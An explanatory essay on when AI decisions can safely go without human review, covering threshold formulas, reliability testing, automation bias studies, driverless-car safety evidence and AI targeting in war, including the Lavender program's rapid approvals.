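A gate limits the error rate regardless of how much the company could save by checking less. The threshold formula can give each field its own *L*, so that amounts need higher confidence than street names, but it will accept any error rate if checking costs enough. The company still has to decide where to set the gate's limit, and Lonkar leaves that to whoever is responsible for the workflow. The same date might be a minor detail in a search index but critical when it sets a filing deadline.

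The confidence score should also cover the whole decision, because a system can read each digit of a figure with near certainty and still put the figure in the wrong column. Balance checks help here too. If the software reads a payroll debit as a credit, the statement's running balance won't add up, and the software can then send the page to a person regardless of the confidence score.

### When a person makes a good system worse

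In the cases so far, the reviewer checks a finished output, but often a person looks at the evidence, sees the AI's recommendation and combines the two. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues ask when the AI alone would do better than this person in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026).

In Amin and colleagues' model, the person and the AI each draw clues from a common pool, and some of the AI's clues are ones the person already has. A drone analyst might see a truck in a video and judge that it is carrying rockets. Software that processed the same video then flags the truck. An analyst who treats the flag as independent confirmation counts the video twice. They call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

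In the model, the *precision* of evidence is how closely it pins down the answer. Let *b* be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, *h* that of the person's evidence, *a* that of the AI's, T the sum of all three, and λ the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The expected squared error is 1/(b + a) for the AI alone. For a person who uses the AI but double-counts the shared clues, it is 1/T + 2λa/T², where the second term is the error added by the overlap.

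The margin by which the AI must outperform the person therefore depends on λ. If b and h are both 1 and the person already has a fifth of the AI's clues, it is better for the AI to decide alone once its evidence is about 3.1 times as precise as the person's. If they share half the clues, the AI's evidence needs to be only 1.4 times as precise. If they share more than three-quarters, the AI should decide alone as soon as it is better than the person. When more than half the clues overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse than they would without it.

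Amin and colleagues describe automation as inevitable if AI keeps improving and people keep misusing it in this way. But if the person weighed the overlap correctly, the AI alone would never be the best choice in this model, because the person could always add whatever the AI lacked. So the result supports training reviewers, or showing them which evidence the AI has already used, at least as much as removing them. The model also leaves out the cost of the person's time. If a review costs $5, automation can be cheaper even when the reviewer reasons perfectly.

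A reviewer is most useful when they have information the software lacks. A clerk can add new evidence by phoning the hotel, but adds little by rereading an email the program has already processed.

### Testing the software and the reviewer together

Two systems with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show this in *READY or Not*, using READY, a method for testing software, threshold and reviewer together. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. They ran 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Answers above a confidence threshold stood without review, and the rest were notionally sent to a clinician.

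For each system, Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to find the threshold that met a reliability target with the least review. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. Overall reliability is the share of cases accepted without review times their accuracy, plus the share reviewed times the reviewer's accuracy.

Without review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the first half of the cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%, so their accuracy was nearly equal. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician, but Sonnet 5 only had to send 29.6% because its mistakes were easier to identify from its confidence. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well mistakes could be identified from confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and in the first half it met the target only when clinicians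 reviewed every case.

A company choosing between two products should therefore compare how well each one's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Using the formula with a single average accuracy would hide the difference between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5.

The test is weak because Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review resolves 90% of cases correctly, and no clinician reviewed the cases sent for review. The assumption also limits the results. The answers that the systems kept were always less than 90% accurate, so an arrangement could reach 90% only by sending every case to a person. Every system needed review on more than 90% of cases to meet a target of 85%, partly because the method adds a five-point margin to the target, which here raised it to the 90% maximum. The cases that software sends to a person also tend to be harder, so a reviewer's average success rate on ordinary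 cases may overstate their accuracy on these.

### Rare targets

In targeting, an accuracy figure is most likely to mislead when it is measured on a test set with a much higher proportion of targets than the real world. Detectors have two accuracy figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of targets that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-targets that it does not flag.

In a town of 10,000 people, 10 of whom are fighters, a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag all or nearly all of the fighters. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,990 people, which is about 100. About 10 of the roughly 110 people flagged would be fighters, so only about 9% of the flags would be right. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, half of the flags were right; the share is lower here because fighters are ten times rarer.

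The formula's *p* should be that 9%. If the same detector scanned a camp where half of the 10,000 people were fighters, 99% of its flags would be right. Because this share differs so much between the town and the camp, a test in one place cannot supply the threshold for the other. For 99% of flags in the town to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 100,000.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one means a 6.5% chance of disease, while flags from both mean an 83.1% chance if they rely on different evidence. In the town, a second, independent detector of the same quality would raise the share of correct flags from 9% to about 91%. But if the second check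 is an analyst watching the same video, the 100 civilians the software wrongly flagged as fighters may well look like fighters to the analyst too.

The same detector is very good at ruling people out. Of the roughly 9,890 people it does not flag, 99.999% are not fighters. A force could therefore let the software clear people without review and have a person examine every flag. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, formalise this kind of arrangement with two thresholds. The software classifies cases below the lower threshold as negative and those above the upper one as positive, and people review the rest. If the number of reviews is fixed and the goal is to maximise correct answers, the best cases to review are those with an estimated probability closest to 50%. That advice assumes that reviewers are perfect, the software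 is perfectly calibrated and all mistakes are equally bad. The last assumption is far from true for weapons, because a false positive kills someone, while a false negative may let a fighter get away.

### Applying the formula to lethal force

Applying the formula to a strike requires a price for a wrongful death, because *c* and *L* must be in the same unit. A commander who chooses a threshold implies such a price, even though many people object to setting one. If a review costs $500 in time and lost opportunities, the reviewer misses 20% of errors, and the weapon may fire without approval at 99% confidence, then the commander has valued a wrongful strike at $62,500. At 99.9%, the figure is $625,000. Setting a reliability target, as READY does, also implies a price without stating it.

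If a wrongful death is treated as infinitely bad, the accuracy at which review can stop depends on what the reviewer may do. If the reviewer can only veto strikes, the threshold becomes 100%, and the person always stays. If the reviewer can also order strikes that the software advised against, some of those will be wrongful too. The cost of review then drops out of the formula, and the decision depends on which arrangement causes fewer wrongful deaths, so the person is not guaranteed to stay.

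Delay can also kill people, in which case the threshold can be calculated in deaths instead of dollars. Suppose a ship's radar reports an incoming missile, and stopping to check means an average of one extra death among the crew. If the object is really an airliner, firing kills 150 people. A reviewer who misses 20% of errors would prevent an average of 120 of those deaths, so the threshold is 1 − 1/120, or 99.2%. This treats a sailor's death and a passenger's death as equally bad. If the captain gives each sailor ten times the weight of a passenger, the same calculation gives a threshold of 91.7%.

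The formula also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. Lijo notes that somebody other than the worker often bears the loss from an uncaught error. If $180 of the $200 loss from a wrong match falls on the customer, and the wholesaler counts only its own $20, its threshold drops from 96.9% to 68.75%. The wholesaler still has some reason to care about the customer's loss, because an angry customer can leave. Civilians under a drone have no such leverage, and the force that saves time by skipping review bears little of the harm. Counting every loss in full would correct the threshold, but it would not make it fair for one group to benefit from skipping review while another is harmed by the errors.

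Finally, the formula treats each case separately, but many copies of the same software can fail together. If 1,000 drones each make one strike a day with a one-in-1,000 chance of error, and their errors are independent, they make one wrongful strike a day on average and more than five on fewer than one day in 1,000. If the errors instead all come from a shared flaw that some unusual condition triggers one day in 1,000, all 1,000 drones hit the wrong targets on that day and none do on the other days. The average is the same, so the formula gives both fleets the same threshold. A thousand wrong invoices would disrupt the wholesaler's work for about a week, but a thousand wrongful strikes could start a war before anyone found the fault.

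Chatrath and colleagues allow for a limit on the chance of a severe event, separate from the reliability target. Such a limit could rule out the second fleet and permit the first. Someone would still have to decide how many deaths count as severe and how small the chance must be. They would also have to find the shared flaw, even though every drone in the fleet could have a perfect record in tests under ordinary conditions.

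## Proving that a system reaches the required accuracy

The system must be 96.9% accurate on the wholesaler's harder payments before clerks can stop checking them, and a test of 95 payments with no errors is enough to show that. When a mistake costs $50,000, the system must be 99.9875% accurate, or make at most one error in 8,000 cases, and showing that takes about 24,000 cases with no errors.

### What a test without errors shows

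If software errs on 1% of cases, the chance that it gets 300 independent cases right in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So when software gets 300 right in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. In general, with no errors in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Lonkar gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), under which it takes 2,995 cases without an error to show that the error rate is at most 0.1%. The test can't show whether the software is much better than the bound.

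An error or two during the test raises the number of cases a good deal.

| Errors in the test | Upper bound on the error rate | Cases needed for 96.9% | For 99.9% | For 99.9875% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 95 | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 150 | 4,700 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 200 | 6,300 | 50,000 |

The company has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 24,000 cases but would extend the test to 38,000 if it saw one error, software that errs exactly once in 8,000 cases would pass about 7.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed by the 95% confidence the tester reports.

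Good software often fails these tests. If its true error rate is one in 16,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 24,000 cases without an error. A test of 84,000 cases that allows five errors is just as strict about bad software, but the same good software would pass it 57% of the time.

Few companies have 24,000 cases in which the expensive mistake could happen. For the wholesaler, the $50,000 mistake was shipping a very large order to an impostor. If it gets 200 very large orders a year, collecting 24,000 would take 120 years.

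A small test can look much more convincing than it is. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, trained software to sort photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect, and it got 268 of 270 test images right. The software could act alone only if its confidence was at least 0.90 and at least 0.10 above its confidence in the second-best answer. Just 33 images qualified, about 12% of the total, and it got all 33 right. Even so, the 95% interval for its accuracy on such images runs from 89.43% to 100%, so the perfect score is compatible with an error in every ten images. (This interval is two-sided, which makes it a little wider than the 3/n rule, whose lower limit would be about 91%.)

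The software was also right on all 223 images with confidence between 0.60 and 0.90, and both of its errors were among the 14 images below 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 would therefore have given 256 right out of 256, and a lower limit of about 98.8%. But anyone who picks a threshold because it excludes the errors must test it on new images. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya set their threshold before the test, so their figure is more believable, even though it is less impressive.

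Comparing several products causes the same problem. If a company tests ten products that all fall short of the required accuracy, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. Lonkar advises keeping a sealed set of cases for a final test of the winning product.

### What breaks the calculation

In the 3/n rule, n is the number of independent cases, but many business records are related. Suppose the wholesaler tests 24,000 payments from 300 customers, each of which always sends remittance advice in its own format. If the software reads a given format either correctly every time or wrongly every time, the test has only 300 independent cases, and the bound rises from 0.0125% to 1%. Lonkar warns about this problem with invoices that share a supplier's template.

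A language model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, so it can be worth running the same 1,000 payments 24 times, but this does not produce 24,000 independent cases. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

The answer key can be wrong too. It usually comes from clerks' past work. If clerks mismatched one payment in 1,000, a perfect program would appear to make 24 errors in 24,000 payments, while a program that had learned the clerks' mistakes would appear to make none. Lonkar proposes having two people label each critical field separately, settle their disagreements, and mark ambiguous items as ambiguous.

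*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to test a system and the cases it handles in use. When Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya blurred their steel images, altered the brightness and added noise, accuracy fell from 99.26% to 87.78% at the mildest setting and to 38.52% at the next. Software that easily passed its test might lose accuracy in a similar way in a factory with a dirty camera lens.

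The US Air Force had this problem with an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published in December 2021, the program first worked on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then tested it on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" in this test but was 90% confident. The 90% was the program's own estimate, not a measured accuracy. A force that let this program act without review whenever its confidence was above 85% would have acted mostly on mistakes. Simpson blamed the training data. Pictures of an enemy's missiles from every angle are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

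Software updates also weaken old evidence. Lonkar would have a company requalify the system after any change to the model, its instructions, the threshold or the checking rules. The wholesaler gets about 3,300 payments a month. If its supplier updates the model monthly, even a month without errors supports an upper bound on the error rate of only 0.09%, about seven times the 0.0125% limit. The 3/n rule can't give partial weight to results from before an update, which seems wasteful because most updates probably change little.

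An opponent who adapts does the most to make test results unreliable. A test measures how often software fails on the cases it happens to meet, while an opponent looks for the cases on which it fails and produces more of them. A dishonest buyer can do this with $490 damage claims, and an army can do it with nets, paint and decoys. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian weapon maker, Matviyuk, who says autonomous targeting is effective in massive offensives "where targets are not camouflaged", which gives an enemy a reason to camouflage them.

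### Releasing payment software in stages

One test can't settle all this, so a company does better to give the software authority gradually and keep measuring. Lonkar describes a sequence that starts in *shadow mode*, in which the software's outputs affect nothing.

For the wholesaler, this could mean running the software on every payment for three months, about 10,000 in all, while entering only the clerks' matches in the accounts. The clerks shouldn't see the software's proposals, because they might copy them. A senior clerk settles each disagreement and rechecks a random sample of the agreements, since the clerk and the software can make the same mistake. The wholesaler then has error rates for both the software and the clerks on the same payments.

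Next, the clerks see the proposals and approve or correct them. This is the time to measure how many of the software's errors they miss and how many correct matches they wrongly change, because these two quantities affect the threshold most.

The software can then start posting a narrow class of payments by itself, such as those under $1,000 with the right invoice number and the exact amount. The dollar limit caps the damage from unforeseen problems. But small payments may be easier to match, so a good record on them is weak evidence about large ones. The wholesaler should widen the class only after testing the software on the payments it wants to add.

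Once the software posts payments without review, the wholesaler can't rely on complaints to reveal wrong matches, so it needs a clerk to audit a random sample of the posted payments by matching them from scratch. Suppose the software posts 32,000 payments a year with an error rate of 0.5%. Each month, a clerk audits 100 of them at $5 each, and the wholesaler resumes human review if the clerk finds three or more errors.

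At the usual error rate, this rule raises a false alarm about once in six years. If a bank changes its statement format and the error rate jumps to 5%, the rule has an 88% chance of catching the problem within the first month. If the error rate rises only to 2%, the chance is 32% each month, so detection would take about three months on average, during which the software would post about 160 wrong matches. The wholesaler could pay for a larger sample or watch for early signs, such as a rise in payments with no invoice number. Lonkar treats such signs as a reason to sample more, because a change in the payments doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

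Withdrawing automation has to be easy. Lonkar wants the company to keep the last version that passed, be able to return to it, and decide before launch who has the authority to do so. Without that decision, the manager who promised the savings may decide whether three errors are enough to justify going back.

A random audit is not much use against the $50,000 mistake, because auditing 100 cases a month would take 20 years to reach 24,000 cases. The wholesaler is better off with a fixed rule, such as requiring a phone call before any very large order goes to a new address.

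### What driverless cars have shown on the road

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule, showing that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million.

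Those distances only show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, the same hundred cars would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of proving that it is lower. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

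Much of that evidence now exists. The largest source is Waymo, whose cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The 82% amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 1,000 for human drivers and fewer than 200 for Waymo.

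Waymo needed far fewer than 270 million miles to make the case that its cars reduce injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that its injury-crash rate was already 80% below the human benchmark at 7.1 million miles. Fewer miles were enough because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and an 80% improvement is much easier to detect than the 20% in Kalra and Paddock's example. Their figure of 11 billion miles also came from a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when the number of deaths is zero, one or two. *Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020) reviews similar estimates by Mobileye and Volvo that used the same approximation.

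An outside study supports Waymo's general claim. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research body funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police. IIHS also warned that federal data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

The evidence on deaths is still incomplete. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody dies in those miles, and Waymo's category combines deaths with serious injuries. The software has also changed as the miles accumulated. The cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), while the figure of 1.09 deaths covers all American roads.

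Crash rates also differ a lot between cities. The crash counts and estimated mileage in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) work out to about 3 reported crashes per million driverless miles in Phoenix and 10 in Austin. Phoenix's rate would have been a poor forecast of Austin's, though this doesn't show that the software drives worse in Austin, because traffic differs between the two cities.

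In June, Waymo (2026) added its own analysis of Atlanta, which illustrates how much a company can prove early on in a new city. After 5.4 million miles, the reduction in injury crashes was statistically significant. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, so even a record of none would have been weak evidence of a reduction. Waymo also expands in steps. In July 2026 it planned to carry only employees at first in four new cities, and it was testing a new car model with a specialist on board.

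Some reliability researchers think Kalra and Paddock's approach relies too much on mileage alone. A December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that accident-free driving should add to the confidence the developer could already justify from the car's design and earlier tests. This is more realistic, because developers know something about a car before they put it on the road. But much of the argument is then about how strong that earlier confidence was, and the developer usually has the evidence.

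Kalra and Paddock were right that the proof could not come before release. It came from letting driverless cars carry passengers on weaker evidence, in places where the police, insurers and regulators would hear about most serious crashes. Pedestrians in those cities shared the risk whether or not they had agreed to it.

### Which stages are possible for weapons

Armed forces can copy the early stages by running targeting software on recorded video, on training ranges and in exercises, where a mistake kills nobody. In DASH-2, a US Air Force exercise in 2025, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, some of the AI's plans would not have worked.

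Shadow mode is harder to use in a real war because the correct answers are often unknown. The army knows which vehicles on a training range are tanks, but over enemy territory it often has only its analysts' opinion. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for finding targets, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. If a system is scored against those analysts' judgments, a perfect system will be marked wrong 16% of the time, while a system that copies the analysts, including their mistakes, will get a perfect score.

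Those Maven figures are out of date, and nothing comparable seems to be public for the current version. The Bloomberg article, part of which OODA Loop reproduces, describes the US Army's first such strike, in which soldiers destroyed a tank on a training ground after an AI program had located and identified it. Less than four years later, Maven's algorithms were locating rocket launchers in Yemen. Language models have since helped the system go from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026). In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), an AI chief says that by September 2026 it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. These figures measure speed and use rather than accuracy. Even if Maven were now 99% accurate, 5,000 targets a day would include 50 wrong ones. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast in 2026, the host Jon Bateman said that the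 government won't tell the public whether such systems work.

War Room (2025), a US Army War College journal, reports that AI raised the strike accuracy of small piloted drones in Ukraine from 30–50% to around 80%. That figure appears to be the share of drones that hit what they were aimed at, so it is little evidence of whether the targets were the right ones. A Ukrainian drone pilot quoted in the article wants a human to identify the threat before the AI helps with targeting.

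Real use could supply better evidence. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends putting decision-support AI into command centres during real operations, partly to send feedback to its engineers. This is a military version of the stage in which clerks approve each match. Engineers learn from it only if people have time to notice mistakes. GZERO Media, drawing on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that people are becoming less able to check Maven's work as the process speeds up.

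The later stages need outcomes, and weapons produce few that anyone can verify. The ship's captain who needed 99.2% accuracy before firing without a check would need about 360 encounters with no errors to show that the system reaches it. Few navies will ever face 360 real missile attacks, so the evidence has to come from simulated ones, and its value depends on how realistic the simulation is. To show that the detector in the town wrongly flags no more than one civilian in 100,000, a force would need footage of 300,000 civilians with no false flags. That footage is easier to collect, though footage from one peaceful town may not represent another town under bombardment.

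Random audits are harder still. Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes, verifies the results of 300 and finds no errors. If investigators chose the 300 at random, the error rate is probably below 1%. But if they could reach only sites their own side controlled, they can infer almost nothing about the other 700. The US military's capacity to investigate strikes has also been shrinking. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in 2026 that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%. The team that assesses civilian casualties for the command covering the Middle East went from ten people to one.

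The human baseline is missing for the same reason. According to a National Academies study for the Air Force, users can be expected to judge an AI system against how well the job was done before AI. Waymo could make that comparison because police reports and insurance claims record how often people crash. No similar record shows how often human targeting teams strike the wrong people, so a force could sincerely claim that its software is more accurate than those teams without being able to prove it.

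Withdrawing automation when errors rise is technically simple, but it is least attractive during a battle, when the enemy has just found a weakness and the force most wants the extra speed. Someone would have to set an error limit in advance, as with the wholesaler's limit of three, and the commander would have to follow it even when the evidence was incomplete.

A narrower claim about accuracy is easier to support. A force might show that a program recognises one type of missile launcher, in desert terrain, with one sensor, and permit its use only for that task and in those conditions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey defends such restricted uses, arguing that operators still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. That safeguard depends on the operators noticing when the results look wrong.

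## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

People often fail to notice when software is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept machine output that should be rejected. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described two forms of it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments that were always right contradicted it.

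A payment clerk can make both mistakes. If the software proposes the wrong hotel's invoice, the clerk may approve it. If the software doesn't flag an order for 2,000 chairs, the clerk may not ask whether the hotel meant 200. Both mistakes increase *q*, the threshold formula's term for the share of errors that a reviewer misses.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The simplest cause is a lack of time. If each of the wholesaler's payments takes three minutes to check and a manager allows only 45 seconds, the clerk has time to see that the names agree but not to open the hotel's email about the broken chairs.

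People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), people looked for particular objects in cluttered images, much as airport screeners do. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Lijo's model predicted that people would choose to check good software less, but the people in this experiment missed a larger share of targets even while they were looking. So when the wholesaler's software improves, its clerks may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

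A reviewer also needs information to check the output against. A clerk who sees only a proposed match and a score of 0.97 has little basis for rejecting the match.

Finally, disagreeing can be risky for the reviewer. A clerk who overturns a correct match can't point out that the software was wrong too, as they could after approving an incorrect one. The approval screen can also discourage disagreement by asking for a written reason only when the clerk says no. An analyst who rejects a vehicle as a target has more to fear, because the people in it may later fire on the analyst's own side.

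### People who give way to random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how firmly people hold to their own judgement. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial photographs, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

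The robot's opinions were random, yet when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their answers about 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time and gives way in 60% of disagreements would end up right in only 46% of those disagreements, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The participants were not soldiers, and they could not look at the marked photograph again. An analyst who can replay a video has more reason to keep their first answer. But the participants chose an answer before they heard the robot's, so having reviewers decide first does not protect their judgement if they can then change it.

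Knowing more about AI does not steadily reduce over-reliance on it either. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI program. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the program. People with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A one-day course on AI could therefore make military operators trust it too readily. But the survey covered the general public, and professional training in a particular system may work differently.

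### When the software leaves a case to a person

Under the usual routing rule, the software avoids some bad advice by giving none when its confidence is low and passing the case to a person. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do with such cases. In the study, 259 American clinicians received written cases of hospital patients with severe breathing trouble. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none, and the clinician had to decide which to treat.

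Each clinician judged three cases unaided and then six with the help of an AI model. About half the clinicians saw all the model's predictions. For the others, the software withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table gives the results for the predictions withheld from the second group.

| | Treatment decisions that were right | Absent conditions treated | Present conditions left untreated |
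|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe" so. The predictions they could see may also have drawn their attention away from the other conditions. The rise in untreated conditions was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy, 62% versus 55%, was not.

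Clinicians who had used such tools before left 2 percentage points more of the conditions untreated than they did unaided, compared with 13 points more for the others. Practice may therefore help, although the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which gave the software an advantage over software in a hospital, where wrong predictions have to be identified without knowing the diagnosis.

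This matters for any calculation that treats the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, and a company would make a similar assumption if it applied its clerks' old error rate to the payments the software leaves for them. A clerk who reads "no match found" may put the hotel's $17,640 aside as unidentified, when a clerk without the software would have looked for an invoice that exceeded the payment by the price of four chairs. The company should measure how accurately clerks handle these payments once the software is in use.

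### How often people correct an AI's mistakes

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often people rejected an AI's wrong answer and chose the right one, which is closer to *q*. In one of its experiments, 80 people each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each question, and the researchers picked the questions so that six suggestions were right and four were wrong.

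| What people saw | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suggested answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Also the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Also an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Also the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI alone would have scored 60%, so three of the four groups did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion. Only the group that saw the AI's own explanation did better, and even they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The difference between 48.5% and 72.5% is large, and it came entirely from what the groups saw on the screen.

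The same kind of explanation did not help with visual puzzles. In an experiment with 100 people, those who read an AI-written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5%, though with 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. People working alone solved 24.6% of these puzzles, so they were poorly placed to notice a wrong answer. In another experiment with 27 people, explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate. One plausible reason for the contrast is that readers can check a verbal argument line by line but must largely trust a description of a visual pattern.

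Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the person's answer had been used otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and decided every case. The calculation reused those people's answers, so it is weaker evidence than a separate trial, but it suggests that people made some results worse by overriding the AI when it was confident.

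These correction rates probably understate what a good reviewer can do. Participants got credit only if they found the right answer, but a clerk who suspects a match is wrong can put it on hold and call the customer.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, and approving a payment or a target is a decision. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so cases where combining them tends to hurt are now more common.

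The average over 106 experiments shows that adding a person does not always make a decision better. It is not enough to predict what one company's clerks will do. Most of the experiments also gave the person and the AI much the same evidence, while many real reviewers can get more.

### What is known about people who check figures

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many wrong payment matches a clerk catches. The nearest evidence concerns data entry. In *Preventing Human Error* (2011), Barchard and Pace had students type figures from paper forms into a computer. Some typed everything once, some typed it once and then checked it by eye against the form, and some typed it twice while the computer flagged differences. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as typing twice, and was not significantly better than not checking.

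When clerks approve a proposed match, they look at an invoice number already on the screen and decide that it looks right. For important payments, the wholesaler would do better to have the clerk choose an invoice without seeing the software's choice, then have a program compare the two. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for a sample of payments or for large sums.

Accountants can also trust software too little. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's own estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the audit firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Auditors have to defend their disagreements with clients, and they may feel that citing an AI system is a weak defence. If clerks behave the same way, they will be quicker to accept the software's output when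 it agrees with a big customer than when it indicates that the customer has underpaid.

### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The best-known account of rapid approval in war is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), which +972 Magazine published with the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It rests on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a program called Lavender that gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said the program marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, though the number varied as the army changed the threshold score.

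The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised wide use of the list and did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and described his role as a stamp of approval. The magazine also reported that a second program alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home, and that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

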